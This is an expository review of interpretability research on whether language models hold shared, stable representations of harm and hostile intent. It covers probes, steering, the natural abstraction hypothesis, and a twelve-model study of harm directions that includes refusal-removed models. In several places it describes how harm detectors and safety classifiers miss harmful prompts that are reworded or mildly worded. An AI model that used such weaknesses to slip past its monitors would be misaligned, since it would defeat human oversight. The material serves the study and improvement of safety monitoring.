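# Whether neural networks learn shared, stable representations of harm and hostile intent

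## How researchers look for a concept inside a neural network

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often tell from those numbers whether a request to a language model is harmful. It is less clear whether the numbers reflect a concept of harm that separately trained networks share and retain, or a more fragile signal tied to the wording of certain prompts. An AI system that is allowed to block users or use force only against attackers has to recognise an attack, and its designers need to know whether it will still classify the same acts as attacks after a change of wording or further training. People misjudge hostility too. Gaston (2017) describes soldiers in Afghanistan killing civilians who came too close to a checkpoint, ran away from approaching troops or tended irrigation ditches, because the soldiers assumed these acts signalled an imminent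 threat.

### Harm, harmful requests, hostile intent and attacks

Studies of harm detection tend to conflate four things. Harm is an outcome in which someone is hurt or loses money or privacy. A harmful request is text that asks for something that would help cause harm. Hostile intent is an agent's aim to harm or attack someone. An attack is an act, such as using force or breaking into a computer system. Harm and hostile intent can each occur without the other, as with a careless driver who injures someone or a would-be poisoner who gets the recipe wrong.

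Content moderators also have to distinguish intent from harmful content. Berlin and Swanda (2026) label the two separately in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, and note that earlier safety classifiers did not. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows an intent to harass even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may get harassing material without wanting any. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also separates intent from harm, using one grading prompt to classify the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious and another to grade the severity of harm.

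Military law also distinguishes intent from act. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or other designated people and property, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against them. Either permits self-defence. This definition of hostile intent is narrower than the everyday one, since a person can wish others harm without posing an imminent threat. "Attack" has a broader meaning in law than in everyday use. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), international law defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or defence", so a soldier who returns fire is attacking. A system ordered to act only against aggressors therefore has to do more than detect violence.

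Researchers build their detectors from labelled examples, and the labels can vary a good deal with the definition used. Berlin and Swanda had one language model label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. The sets of labels differed on 0.3% to 2.0% of conversations for hate speech and 20.9% to 58.7% for non-violent crime.

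The name given to a concept can also mislead readers about what a study measures. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) takes its harmful examples from public collections of harmful instructions, so it mainly studies whether a request is harmful, regardless of who sends it or why. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses labels that record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, which is closer to a policy than to a fact about anyone's aims.

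### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes an output for each token and adds it to that token's list. This running sum of the starting values and the layers' outputs so far is called the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

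Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has 26 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 520 activations, one per token in each layer, or about 1.2 million numbers. A researcher has to reduce these to one list per prompt, and the method used affects the result. Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all on a set of prompts kept aside for this purpose. Within that layer, many studies take the activation at the last token, the only position where the model has processed the whole prompt. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens. Llorente-Saguer's main analysis takes the largest value that each number in the list reaches anywhere in the prompt.

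### Directions and the angles between them

An activation with 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The simplest way to look for harm in that space is to ask which way the points shift, on average, between harmless and harmful prompts. The researcher averages the activations for each group (Llorente-Saguer used 100 prompts of each kind), subtracts one average from the other, and divides by the length of the result:

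w = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / ‖mean of harmful − mean of harmless‖

The vector w is the harm direction. To score a new prompt with activation x, researchers compute w·x by multiplying w and x entry by entry and adding up the products.

In an imaginary network whose activations have only two numbers, harmless prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and the harmful average scores 7.2, so the midpoint is 4.7. A new prompt at (3, 5) scores 5.8 and counts as harmful, while one at (5, 1) scores 3.8 and counts as harmless.

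A different set of training prompts might give the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). Because v and w both have length one, the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16°. Although the two directions are close, the prompt at (5, 1) now counts as harmful, because it scores 4.6 along v and the halfway mark between the same two averages is 4.4. A direction of (0.8, −0.6) would be at a right angle to w, with a cosine of 0, and a prompt's score along it would not depend on its position along w.

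In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put the typical cosine expected by chance in Gemma 2 2B at about 0.02. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of roughly 73°, or a cosine of 0.29, between two harm directions from the same layer of the same models, one computed from the last token and the other from the largest values across the prompt. The two directions are much more similar than chance would predict but still far from identical, and both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The harm direction a researcher finds in a network therefore depends partly on how they compute it.

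### Linear probes

A linear probe also scores a prompt by a weighted sum, w·x + b, where b is a constant that fixes the boundary between the classes, but a training procedure searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. These weights need not resemble the mean difference. Suppose that in the two-number network the second number varies widely within each class, perhaps because it also tracks the length of the prompt. Its standard deviation is 4, against 1 for the first number, and the two vary independently. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula, then divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance. The entries become 3/1 and 4/16, and after rescaling the direction is about (1.00, 0.08). This direction lies 48° from the mean difference and separates the classes about twice as well, relative to their spread.

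### Why a good detector can miss most harmful prompts

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, which some papers call AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure averages over every possible alarm threshold, including impractical ones. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 are harmful, a detector that flags 1% of harmless requests raises nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. Some researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful prompts a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

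The two measures can give very different results. In this made-up example, a detector is tested on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. The hard-benign prompts are harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

| Prompts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | 970 | 2 |
| Hard-benign | 30 | 8 |
| Harmful, bluntly worded | 30 | 9 |
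| Harmful, mildly worded | 70 | 6 |

Each blunt harmful prompt scores higher than all 1,000 harmless prompts, and each mildly worded one scores higher than 970 of them. This gives a high AUROC of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.979. Catching the mildly worded prompts would require a threshold below 6, but that would also flag all 30 hard-benign prompts, three times the permitted number. The threshold must therefore stay above 8, where the detector catches 30 harmful prompts and misses 70.

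Real systems show the same pattern. ShieldGemma, Google's nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's comparison but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. It did worst when the harmless prompts contained alarming words. A threshold that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% in a second.

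### Steering

A high score on these measures shows that an activation contains information about harm, but not that later layers use it. Researchers usually test for that by steering, which means altering the activation while the model is running and observing how the answer changes. They can add a multiple of w to move the activation along the direction. In the two-number network, adding 2w moves the prompt at (5, 1) to (6.2, 2.6) and raises its score from 3.8 to 5.8. They can also remove the direction by subtracting (w·x)w, which moves the prompt at (3, 5) to (−0.48, 0.36) and reduces its score to zero.

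Any strong enough intervention will disturb a model, so researchers need controls to check whether an effect is specific to the direction they chose. Galeone and colleagues repeat their interventions with 100 random directions of the same length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

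In experiments with such controls, the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best steers the model. Galeone and colleagues studied two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B. The model always wrapped JSON output in extra formatting marks. A single direction detected these marks and, when added, removed them every time, while random directions had no effect. The second behaviour was inventing facts. A probe distinguished questions about real entities from questions about made-up ones with an AUC of 1.000, but steering along the mean difference between the two made the model fabricate more. The direction they used to produce refusals was nearly perpendicular to both that mean difference (cosine −0.06) and a second detecting direction (cosine 0.12). These experiments did not test harm, and they were mostly done on one small model. Sadeghi and Becker found a milder but more general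 gap between detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three larger models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

A probe turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a displacement added to an activation. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different kinds of mathematical object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If the first number of every activation is recorded in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times as large. The first entry of a steering vector must then be multiplied by ten to describe the same displacement, and the first weight of a probe must be divided by ten to give the same score. The angle between the two lists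 therefore changes with the units, which is one reason an angle is poor evidence about what a direction does.

### Four tests for a shared and stable concept

With these tools researchers can put four separate tests to a supposed concept of harm.

- *Sharing*: it appears in networks that different teams trained independently. The natural abstraction hypothesis, on which many kinds of mind arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured, predicts this.
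- *Meaning*: the signal follows what a prompt means when the wording changes.
- *Use*: the model's behaviour depends on the signal, so that changing one changes the other.
- *Survival*: the signal persists through further training and through deliberate attempts to defeat it.

Finding the same representation in many networks is weak evidence that it captures the intended concept, because many networks can pick up the same irrelevant cue. Llorente-Saguer's harmful training prompts all ended in a full stop, and the harmless ones almost never did. Before end punctuation was removed, a classifier that used only that punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Any language model registers punctuation, so many models could have produced a "harm direction" that separated those prompts well but tracked only the full stop. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point using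 truth probes that failed on negated sentences. It argues that a probe's success shows that an activation carries information correlated with the property, but that this information may be about something else that merely correlates with it.

If benign and malicious prompts come from unrelated collections, the malicious ones might be more technical or more specific, and a detector could succeed by picking up only that difference. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the topic fixed and varying only the property of interest. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 115 sets of prompts, each giving one underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with four rewordings of the ambiguous one.

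A signal that tracks a prompt's meaning may not determine what the model does. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger signal at the model's twentieth layer but still led to a harmful answer. Conversely, if a model declines requests because they contain alarming words, steering along the direction for those words would change its behaviour without involving any concept of harm. The refusal direction, which governs whether a model declines a request, therefore needs to be treated separately from the harm direction.

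Researchers can test whether two models share a concept by transferring either a probe, which reads the concept, or a steering direction, which changes the model's behavior. Activations from different models differ in length and scale and cannot be compared directly, so Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map between each pair of models. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance after transfer. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairings, but nine of the pairings were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

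If a probe still works after a model is trained further, that is weak evidence that it detects the concept itself, because training can preserve a superficial cue as faithfully as a deep one. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which are trained only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. On the original test set, the AUC changed by at most 0.03 in all eight cases. On a second set, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and on one group of later versions they flagged 38% to 68%.

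## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about harm and hostile intent

Separately trained networks might share a concept of harm because the world makes that concept useful to almost any learner. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the general form of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of one part of the world that leaves out most of the detail but keeps what a learner needs to predict other parts. For example, a gas in a box has a vast number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but its temperature, pressure and volume are usually enough to predict its effect on its surroundings.

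### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

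Wentworth expects short summaries to exist because most details of a system don't help predict what happens far away or much later. If balls bounce around in a box, even a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions grows until an observer can predict nothing about any single ball. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, so a later observer can still use them. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarises a follow-up that compared two distant regions, of 110 variables each, in randomly connected networks. The information relevant between the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports abstractability, but it did not test human compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

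Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, networks might all converge on a summary such as "text that people object to" rather than on harm. The convergence claim also resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis about AI models, which followed studies in which more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### Natural latents

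In 2021 Wentworth was still unsure what a theorem about convergence should state. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved one about two observers of the same world. A latent is a quantity that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what it does see, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

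- *Mediation*: for an observer who knows Λ, the observations are independent of each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are close to zero, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty before it lands.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant one.

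Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever latent Bob has chosen. Bob's latent must contain any information X₁ and X₂ share, because they are independent given that latent. Alice can read her latent from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share, and Bob's latent must contain it.

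The converse also holds, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of translating from any latent Bob might have only if hers can be recovered from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly in their predictions, which two language models never quite do. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some sets of observations have no natural latent, so each candidate concept needs its own argument.

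### A burglar's intent

Suppose that half of the people whom the police stop behind a row of houses at night intend to burgle one. The officers have three clues: tools, route and phone messages. Each clue looks incriminating for 95% of burglars and 5% of everyone else, and nothing except intent links the clues. (The numbers are invented.)

Among all the people stopped, incriminating tools and an incriminating route occur together 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. Among burglars, they occur together 90% of the time, which is the rate expected if the two were independent (0.95 × 0.95). An officer who already knows that someone is a burglar therefore learns nothing about his route from his tools, so intent satisfies mediation.

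Redundancy depends on how reliably each clue indicates intent. An officer starts with one bit of uncertainty about intent, and any single clue reduces it to 0.29 bits. By the theorem, another observer's explanation of two such clues leaves at most twice that, or about 0.57 bits, which is a fairly loose guarantee. If each clue were right only 70% of the time, one clue would leave 0.88 bits and intent would be a poor natural latent. Grouping weak clues helps, since an officer who takes the majority verdict of eleven independent 70% clues is right 92% of the time, which leaves at most 0.40 bits. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500.

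*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a different redundancy condition, which only requires each part to be about as informative as all the parts together. The burglar's clues also fall somewhat short of this condition, because all three together leave just 0.04 bits of uncertainty.

Real burglars fit the model less well. One who plans to enter through a skylight may carry a rope, walk where he can see the roofs, and text a friend about ladders. These clues stay correlated if we know only that he intends a burglary, but not once we know his plan, so the natural latent is the plan. "Hostile intent" is a broader category that also covers poisoners and hackers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will group their plans together. A careful burglar also hides his tools and deletes his messages, which weakens redundancy in the cases where it would help detection most.

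### Why intent may converge more readily than harm

There is still good reason to think intent is a natural abstraction. A single aim explains many seemingly unrelated clues, and a learner that represents the aim can predict what the person will do next. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that agents may need a separate theory, because an agent makes many factors work together towards one result, whereas the summary properties of a gas come from averaging over many similar parts. If anything, this coordination should leave more redundant traces of the agent's aim.

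The word "hostile" is harder to account for, because the same immediate aim can be hostile in one case and legitimate in another. Police officers with a search warrant may, like a burglar, carry a crowbar, approach from the back and exchange messages about when the occupant will be out. They also share the burglar's immediate aim of getting into the house without the occupant's consent. To classify one entry as hostile and the other as legitimate, a learner needs facts about law and authority as well as about what the people are trying to do. Hostile intent is an aim to harm someone, so it also inherits any difficulty in the concept of harm.

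Some harms seem about as natural an abstraction as temperature. A broken leg shows up in an X-ray, a limp, a hospital bill and weeks off work, and an observer can infer much of the rest from any one of these. The general concept of harm is a harder case because calling something a harm requires a baseline. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg leaves the patient worse off than before the infection but better off than dead. Calling something a harm also requires a view about whose interests count. Rat poison harms rats, and a new bakery may ruin the owner of the old one, but many people wouldn't count either as a harm to prevent.

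One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that a human concept can be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and that this is more plausible for trees than for justice, because ideas of justice also depend on people's social instincts. Another argued that people revise their concepts to suit their values and tools. The commenter's example was American law, which gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height until lawmakers narrowed that right after the invention of the aeroplane.

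Wentworth replied that values influence which concepts a mind uses but not which concepts are available. An alien that did not care about anything on Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree, but it would not have one slightly different from the human concept. He thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between them. He took the aeroplane case to show only that people define their concepts badly and have to patch the definitions when new cases arise.

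That reply works better for trees than for harm. Lawmakers had to weigh the landowner's control against the traveller's convenience, and further study of land or air would not have settled how. One could instead apply the hypothesis to narrower concepts, treating injury, death and loss of property as natural abstractions and "harm" as a selection from them that reflects values. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values because cultures differ so much.

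### How far people agree about harm

Human compatibility requires that people share a concept for the networks to match. There is some direct evidence that they do for concrete objects. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a brain-imaging experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011) that used words and drawings for tools and dwellings. They trained a classifier on the brain activity that words evoked in all participants but one, then used it to classify the activity that drawings evoked in the remaining participant. It reliably told the categories apart for 8 of 12 participants.

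The evidence on harm is less reassuring. Berlin and Swanda's labels for non-violent crime changed a good deal depending on the definition used. A language model assigned these labels, so they do not measure how much people disagree, but human raters applying a written policy face the same choice of definition.

Two people who label a request differently may still have the same concepts. They may disagree about the facts, as the soldiers in Gaston's examples would have disagreed with the farmers they shot about whether tending an irrigation ditch was a threat. They may also be applying different definitions or disagree about whose interests count. Only disagreement about interests ties harm closely to values, and a single agreement figure combines all three kinds of disagreement.

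Raw agreement rates can also overstate how much raters share a judgment. If two people each mark a random 10% of prompts as harmful, they will agree on 82% of prompts by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Two raters who mark prompts at that rate and agree on 91% are therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A network trained to match their labels cannot show a more precise shared concept than the labels contain.

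### Objections to the theory

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised several objections to Wentworth's work. The most important one for probes is about how a network encodes information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when their output contains all the information in the input. Two networks could likewise contain the same information about harm without any usable way to translate between them. Wentworth agreed, and said he was working on the problem. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activations can recover the information about harm, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can.

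Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, the position of either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. Physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives the universe a preferred division into neighbouring regions. His critics doubted that this was enough, since the centre of mass is a reasonable variable to use. Text has no obvious equivalent of physical regions, and a researcher could treat words, sentences or whole documents as the parts.

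Another objection was that the early theorems described infinite distances, but useful concepts work at finite ones. For example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing nearby but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and the 2025 theorem covers finite sets of observations and allows for approximation.

The critics also worried that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he had run fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments to find the right theory rather than to produce defensible proof. The research effort is small, equivalent to one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

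*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) disputes convergence itself, arguing that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are similar. Its main example is a game on a grid of black and white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it benefits from concepts of "top half" and "bottom half". Another scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so it benefits from different concepts, although both players see the same grid and have the same memory limits. The post concludes that two systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals before they will share abstractions. With all those conditions, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

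Wentworth accepted only one of the conditions in full, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He argued that different senses delay convergence but do not prevent it, since people cannot see infrared or radio waves but still came to use concepts of both. He rejected the conditions on constraints and goals, and said that finding systems that fail to converge when their goals and constraints differ would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. He added that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the systems must acquire them. A system that plays only one small pixel game arguably does not meet these requirements. In principle, a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but Wentworth thinks that reasoning has to use them to be both correct and computationally efficient.

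In another reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, both players share a board, so each has to predict the other's moves and has a reason to learn the other's concepts. Wentworth had earlier agreed with a similar point, that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural once influential agents use it. This matters for language models because people constantly write about harm, argue over it and act on their opinions of it. A model that predicts human text therefore benefits from a concept of what people call harmful, even if nothing outside human society corresponds to it.

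### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a less ambitious alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis. It holds that learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, and that the similarity may break down when the data, the pressures or the learner's design change. The post draws this idea from evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid are predators in the same water but have no backbone, and they look very different.

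The post allows for much agreement between learners. Every learner has limited computing power and benefits from compressing its data, so the post predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic and solid objects. Its example of a fragile concept comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier recognises an apple much as people do, but adding a carefully chosen pattern of noise that people barely notice can make it label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Fooling those classifiers took changes that people could understand, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a "dinosaur". The more human-like concepts depended on a particular feature of the classifier's design as well as on the pictures.

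The post then raises the same possibility about goodness. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, acquired a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, it should stay close to the human one as models become more capable. If it is merely convergent, the model's concept and the human one may agree in ordinary cases but diverge when further training or a determined search exploits their differences. The post leaves open which is true.

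A defender of natural abstractions objected in the comments that the two hypotheses are not clearly distinct. The defender argued that learners only need to share the pressures to predict well and to use resources efficiently, which almost all learners do, and that a version requiring more would be too weak to be interesting. But the defender also guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction. Someone can therefore accept Wentworth's hypothesis for trees and temperature and still expect a network's concept of harm to be fragile.

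### Predictions for harm in neural networks

The table shows what to expect if harm or hostile intent is a natural abstraction and what to expect if it is only a convergent one. These predictions are inferences from the arguments above, and the sources do not state most of them specifically for harm.

| Situation | If the concept is natural | If it is only convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Different teams train networks on similar text | The networks share the concept | The networks share the concept |
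| Capable networks learn about the same world through different data, designs and goals | They still share it | They often do not |
| Someone rewords or translates a request | The network's signal follows the meaning | The signal follows the meaning in cases like the training data |
| The training data change slightly | The network has the same concept or a clearly different one | The concept may drift by degrees |
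| Further training gives a network new goals | The concept survives, even if the network acts on it differently | The concept may shift with the new pressures |
| Someone searches for inputs that produce the strongest signal | People also find those inputs harmful | People may find them harmless or meaningless |

It would count against both columns if networks trained on similar text did not share a concept of harm, or if their signals followed the wording of ordinary requests instead of the meaning. The arguments about individual concepts suggest another testable prediction, that narrow concepts such as physical injury or a plan to break into a house should match better across networks than a single concept covering every kind of harm.

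If researchers found no shared, stable representation of harm, Wentworth could say that harm was never a natural abstraction, without giving up the hypothesis as a whole. He also allows that weaker systems use only some of the natural abstractions, so a concept's absence from a small model is poor evidence against the hypothesis. A probe only approximates whatever concept the network has, so an input that fools the probe may not have fooled the network.

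Positive results from language models can't separate the two hypotheses, because nearly all of these models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and both hypotheses predict that such models will agree. Researchers would need to test whether capable networks that learned about people without any text, for example from video or simulated societies, also distinguish an attack from an accident.

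## A harmful-intent direction found in twelve language models

If networks trained on similar text share a concept of harm, each should at least contain a detectable signal for it. Llorente-Saguer looked for one in twelve small language models from four families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama-3.2, and Google's Gemma-3. The study used a base model from each family, an instruction-tuned version, and a copy of that version from which outside developers had removed the tendency to refuse.

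Eight of the twelve models are modified copies of the other four, and two of those four come from the same company. Any evidence of convergence therefore rests on at most four separately trained networks.

### How the study worked

Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction in each model from 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer used another 50 of each kind to choose the layer.

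The test used 670 harmful prompts: 370 unused ones from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from *JailbreakBench* (2024). In JailbreakBench, 18% of the harmful requests come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so not all of them are new. The test also used 750 harmless prompts, 500 from Alpaca and 250 hard-benign ones from *XSTest* (2023).

The simplest direction was the difference between the two averages. Llorente-Saguer then adjusted it to rank the prompts better. With 100 prompts of each kind there are 10,000 pairs of one harmful prompt xᵢ and one harmless prompt xⱼ, and the procedure looks for the direction w of length one that maximises

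U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a pair contributes nearly 1 when the harmful prompt scores far above the harmless one. U is a smooth approximation of the AUROC.

### How well the directions detect harmful prompts

The adjusted directions reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.975 and 70.6% for the plain mean difference. The two directions were only about 9° apart on average, so a small rotation raised detection by about nine percentage points while barely changing the AUROC.

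The models' AUROCs range only from 0.970 to 0.991, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate ranges from 71.3% to 89.4%. Those shares are imprecise because the threshold depends on only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts. The gap between the two measures is extreme for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts. It caught 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were ordinary and 15% to 31% when they were hard-benign. Two other classifiers caught more harmful prompts than the directions did, Llama Guard 3 with 93.2% and WildGuard with 99.6%.

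Averaged over the twelve models, the adjusted directions did best on the collection that had supplied the fitting prompts:

| Source of harmful prompts | AUROC against ordinary prompts | Caught at 1% false positives | AUROC against hard-benign prompts | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 86.7% | 0.996 | 94.1% |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 59.6% | 0.973 | 76.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.963 | 65.0% | 0.970 | 80.7% |

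More than half of the harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, which raises the overall figures, but an AUROC of 0.96 on other collections is still far above chance. With 200 fitting prompts and at least 896 numbers per activation, some direction will almost always separate the fitting prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. A direction fitted to random labels would fail on new prompts, but these directions worked on them.

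Oddly, the hard-benign prompts were easier to tell from harmful ones than the ordinary prompts were. A detector that confused alarming words with harm would have done worst on the hard-benign prompts. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) had found the same pattern, more strongly, in six small Qwen models. A different detector separated harmful prompts from hard-benign ones perfectly, but from ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964. This may be because every XSTest prompt is a question, while AdvBench consists of instructions, so a detector could tell them apart by their grammar.

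The twelve-model study used neither XSTest nor JailbreakBench, although both offer more closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. XSTest includes 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing its safe ones, and JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes in three families of larger models, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones that closely match their wording. It concludes that such probes detect risk but cannot judge context.

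Another reason for caution is that random directions, which should score about 0.5, reached 0.54 to 0.74 in Llorente-Saguer's study, where either end of a direction could count as harmful and the better score was kept. The harmful and harmless prompts evidently differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them slightly.

### Detection without refusal

A detector might pick up signs of a coming refusal in a model's activations instead of harm. Results from the versions with refusal removed make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Llorente-Saguer reports that the AUROCs for these versions are within 0.003 of those for the instruction-tuned versions. That is true of the average over the four families, but individual families differ by more. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.981 and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 83.4% to 71.8%, although the 71.8% figure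 has a wide uncertainty range (45.5% to 84.0%). In Llama-3.2, both measures rose slightly.

The base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or decline requests, had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987. The information that separates these prompts therefore seems to come mostly from learning to predict text.

### Two readings of the same layer

Llorente-Saguer's main analysis takes the largest value in each activation dimension across a prompt's tokens, and these values can come from different tokens. For example, if a three-token prompt has the activations (1, 5), (4, 2) and (2, 3), the largest values are (4, 5), an activation that no token has. Using the last token would instead give (2, 3). A direction fitted to the largest values therefore describes the researcher's summary of the activations, which the network never computes.

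In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared this reading with the activation at the last token, using prompts with and without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat.

| Reading | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, plain prompt | 0.972 | 69.3% |
| Largest values, plain prompt | 0.984 | 81.3% |
| Last token, chat formatting | 0.993 | 90.8% |

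The networks and test prompts are the same in every row. Chat formatting alone raised the share caught by 21.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models in the main analysis. The best reading also varies. For plain prompts, the largest values worked better here than the last token, but Sadeghi and Becker found the last token better for detecting truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

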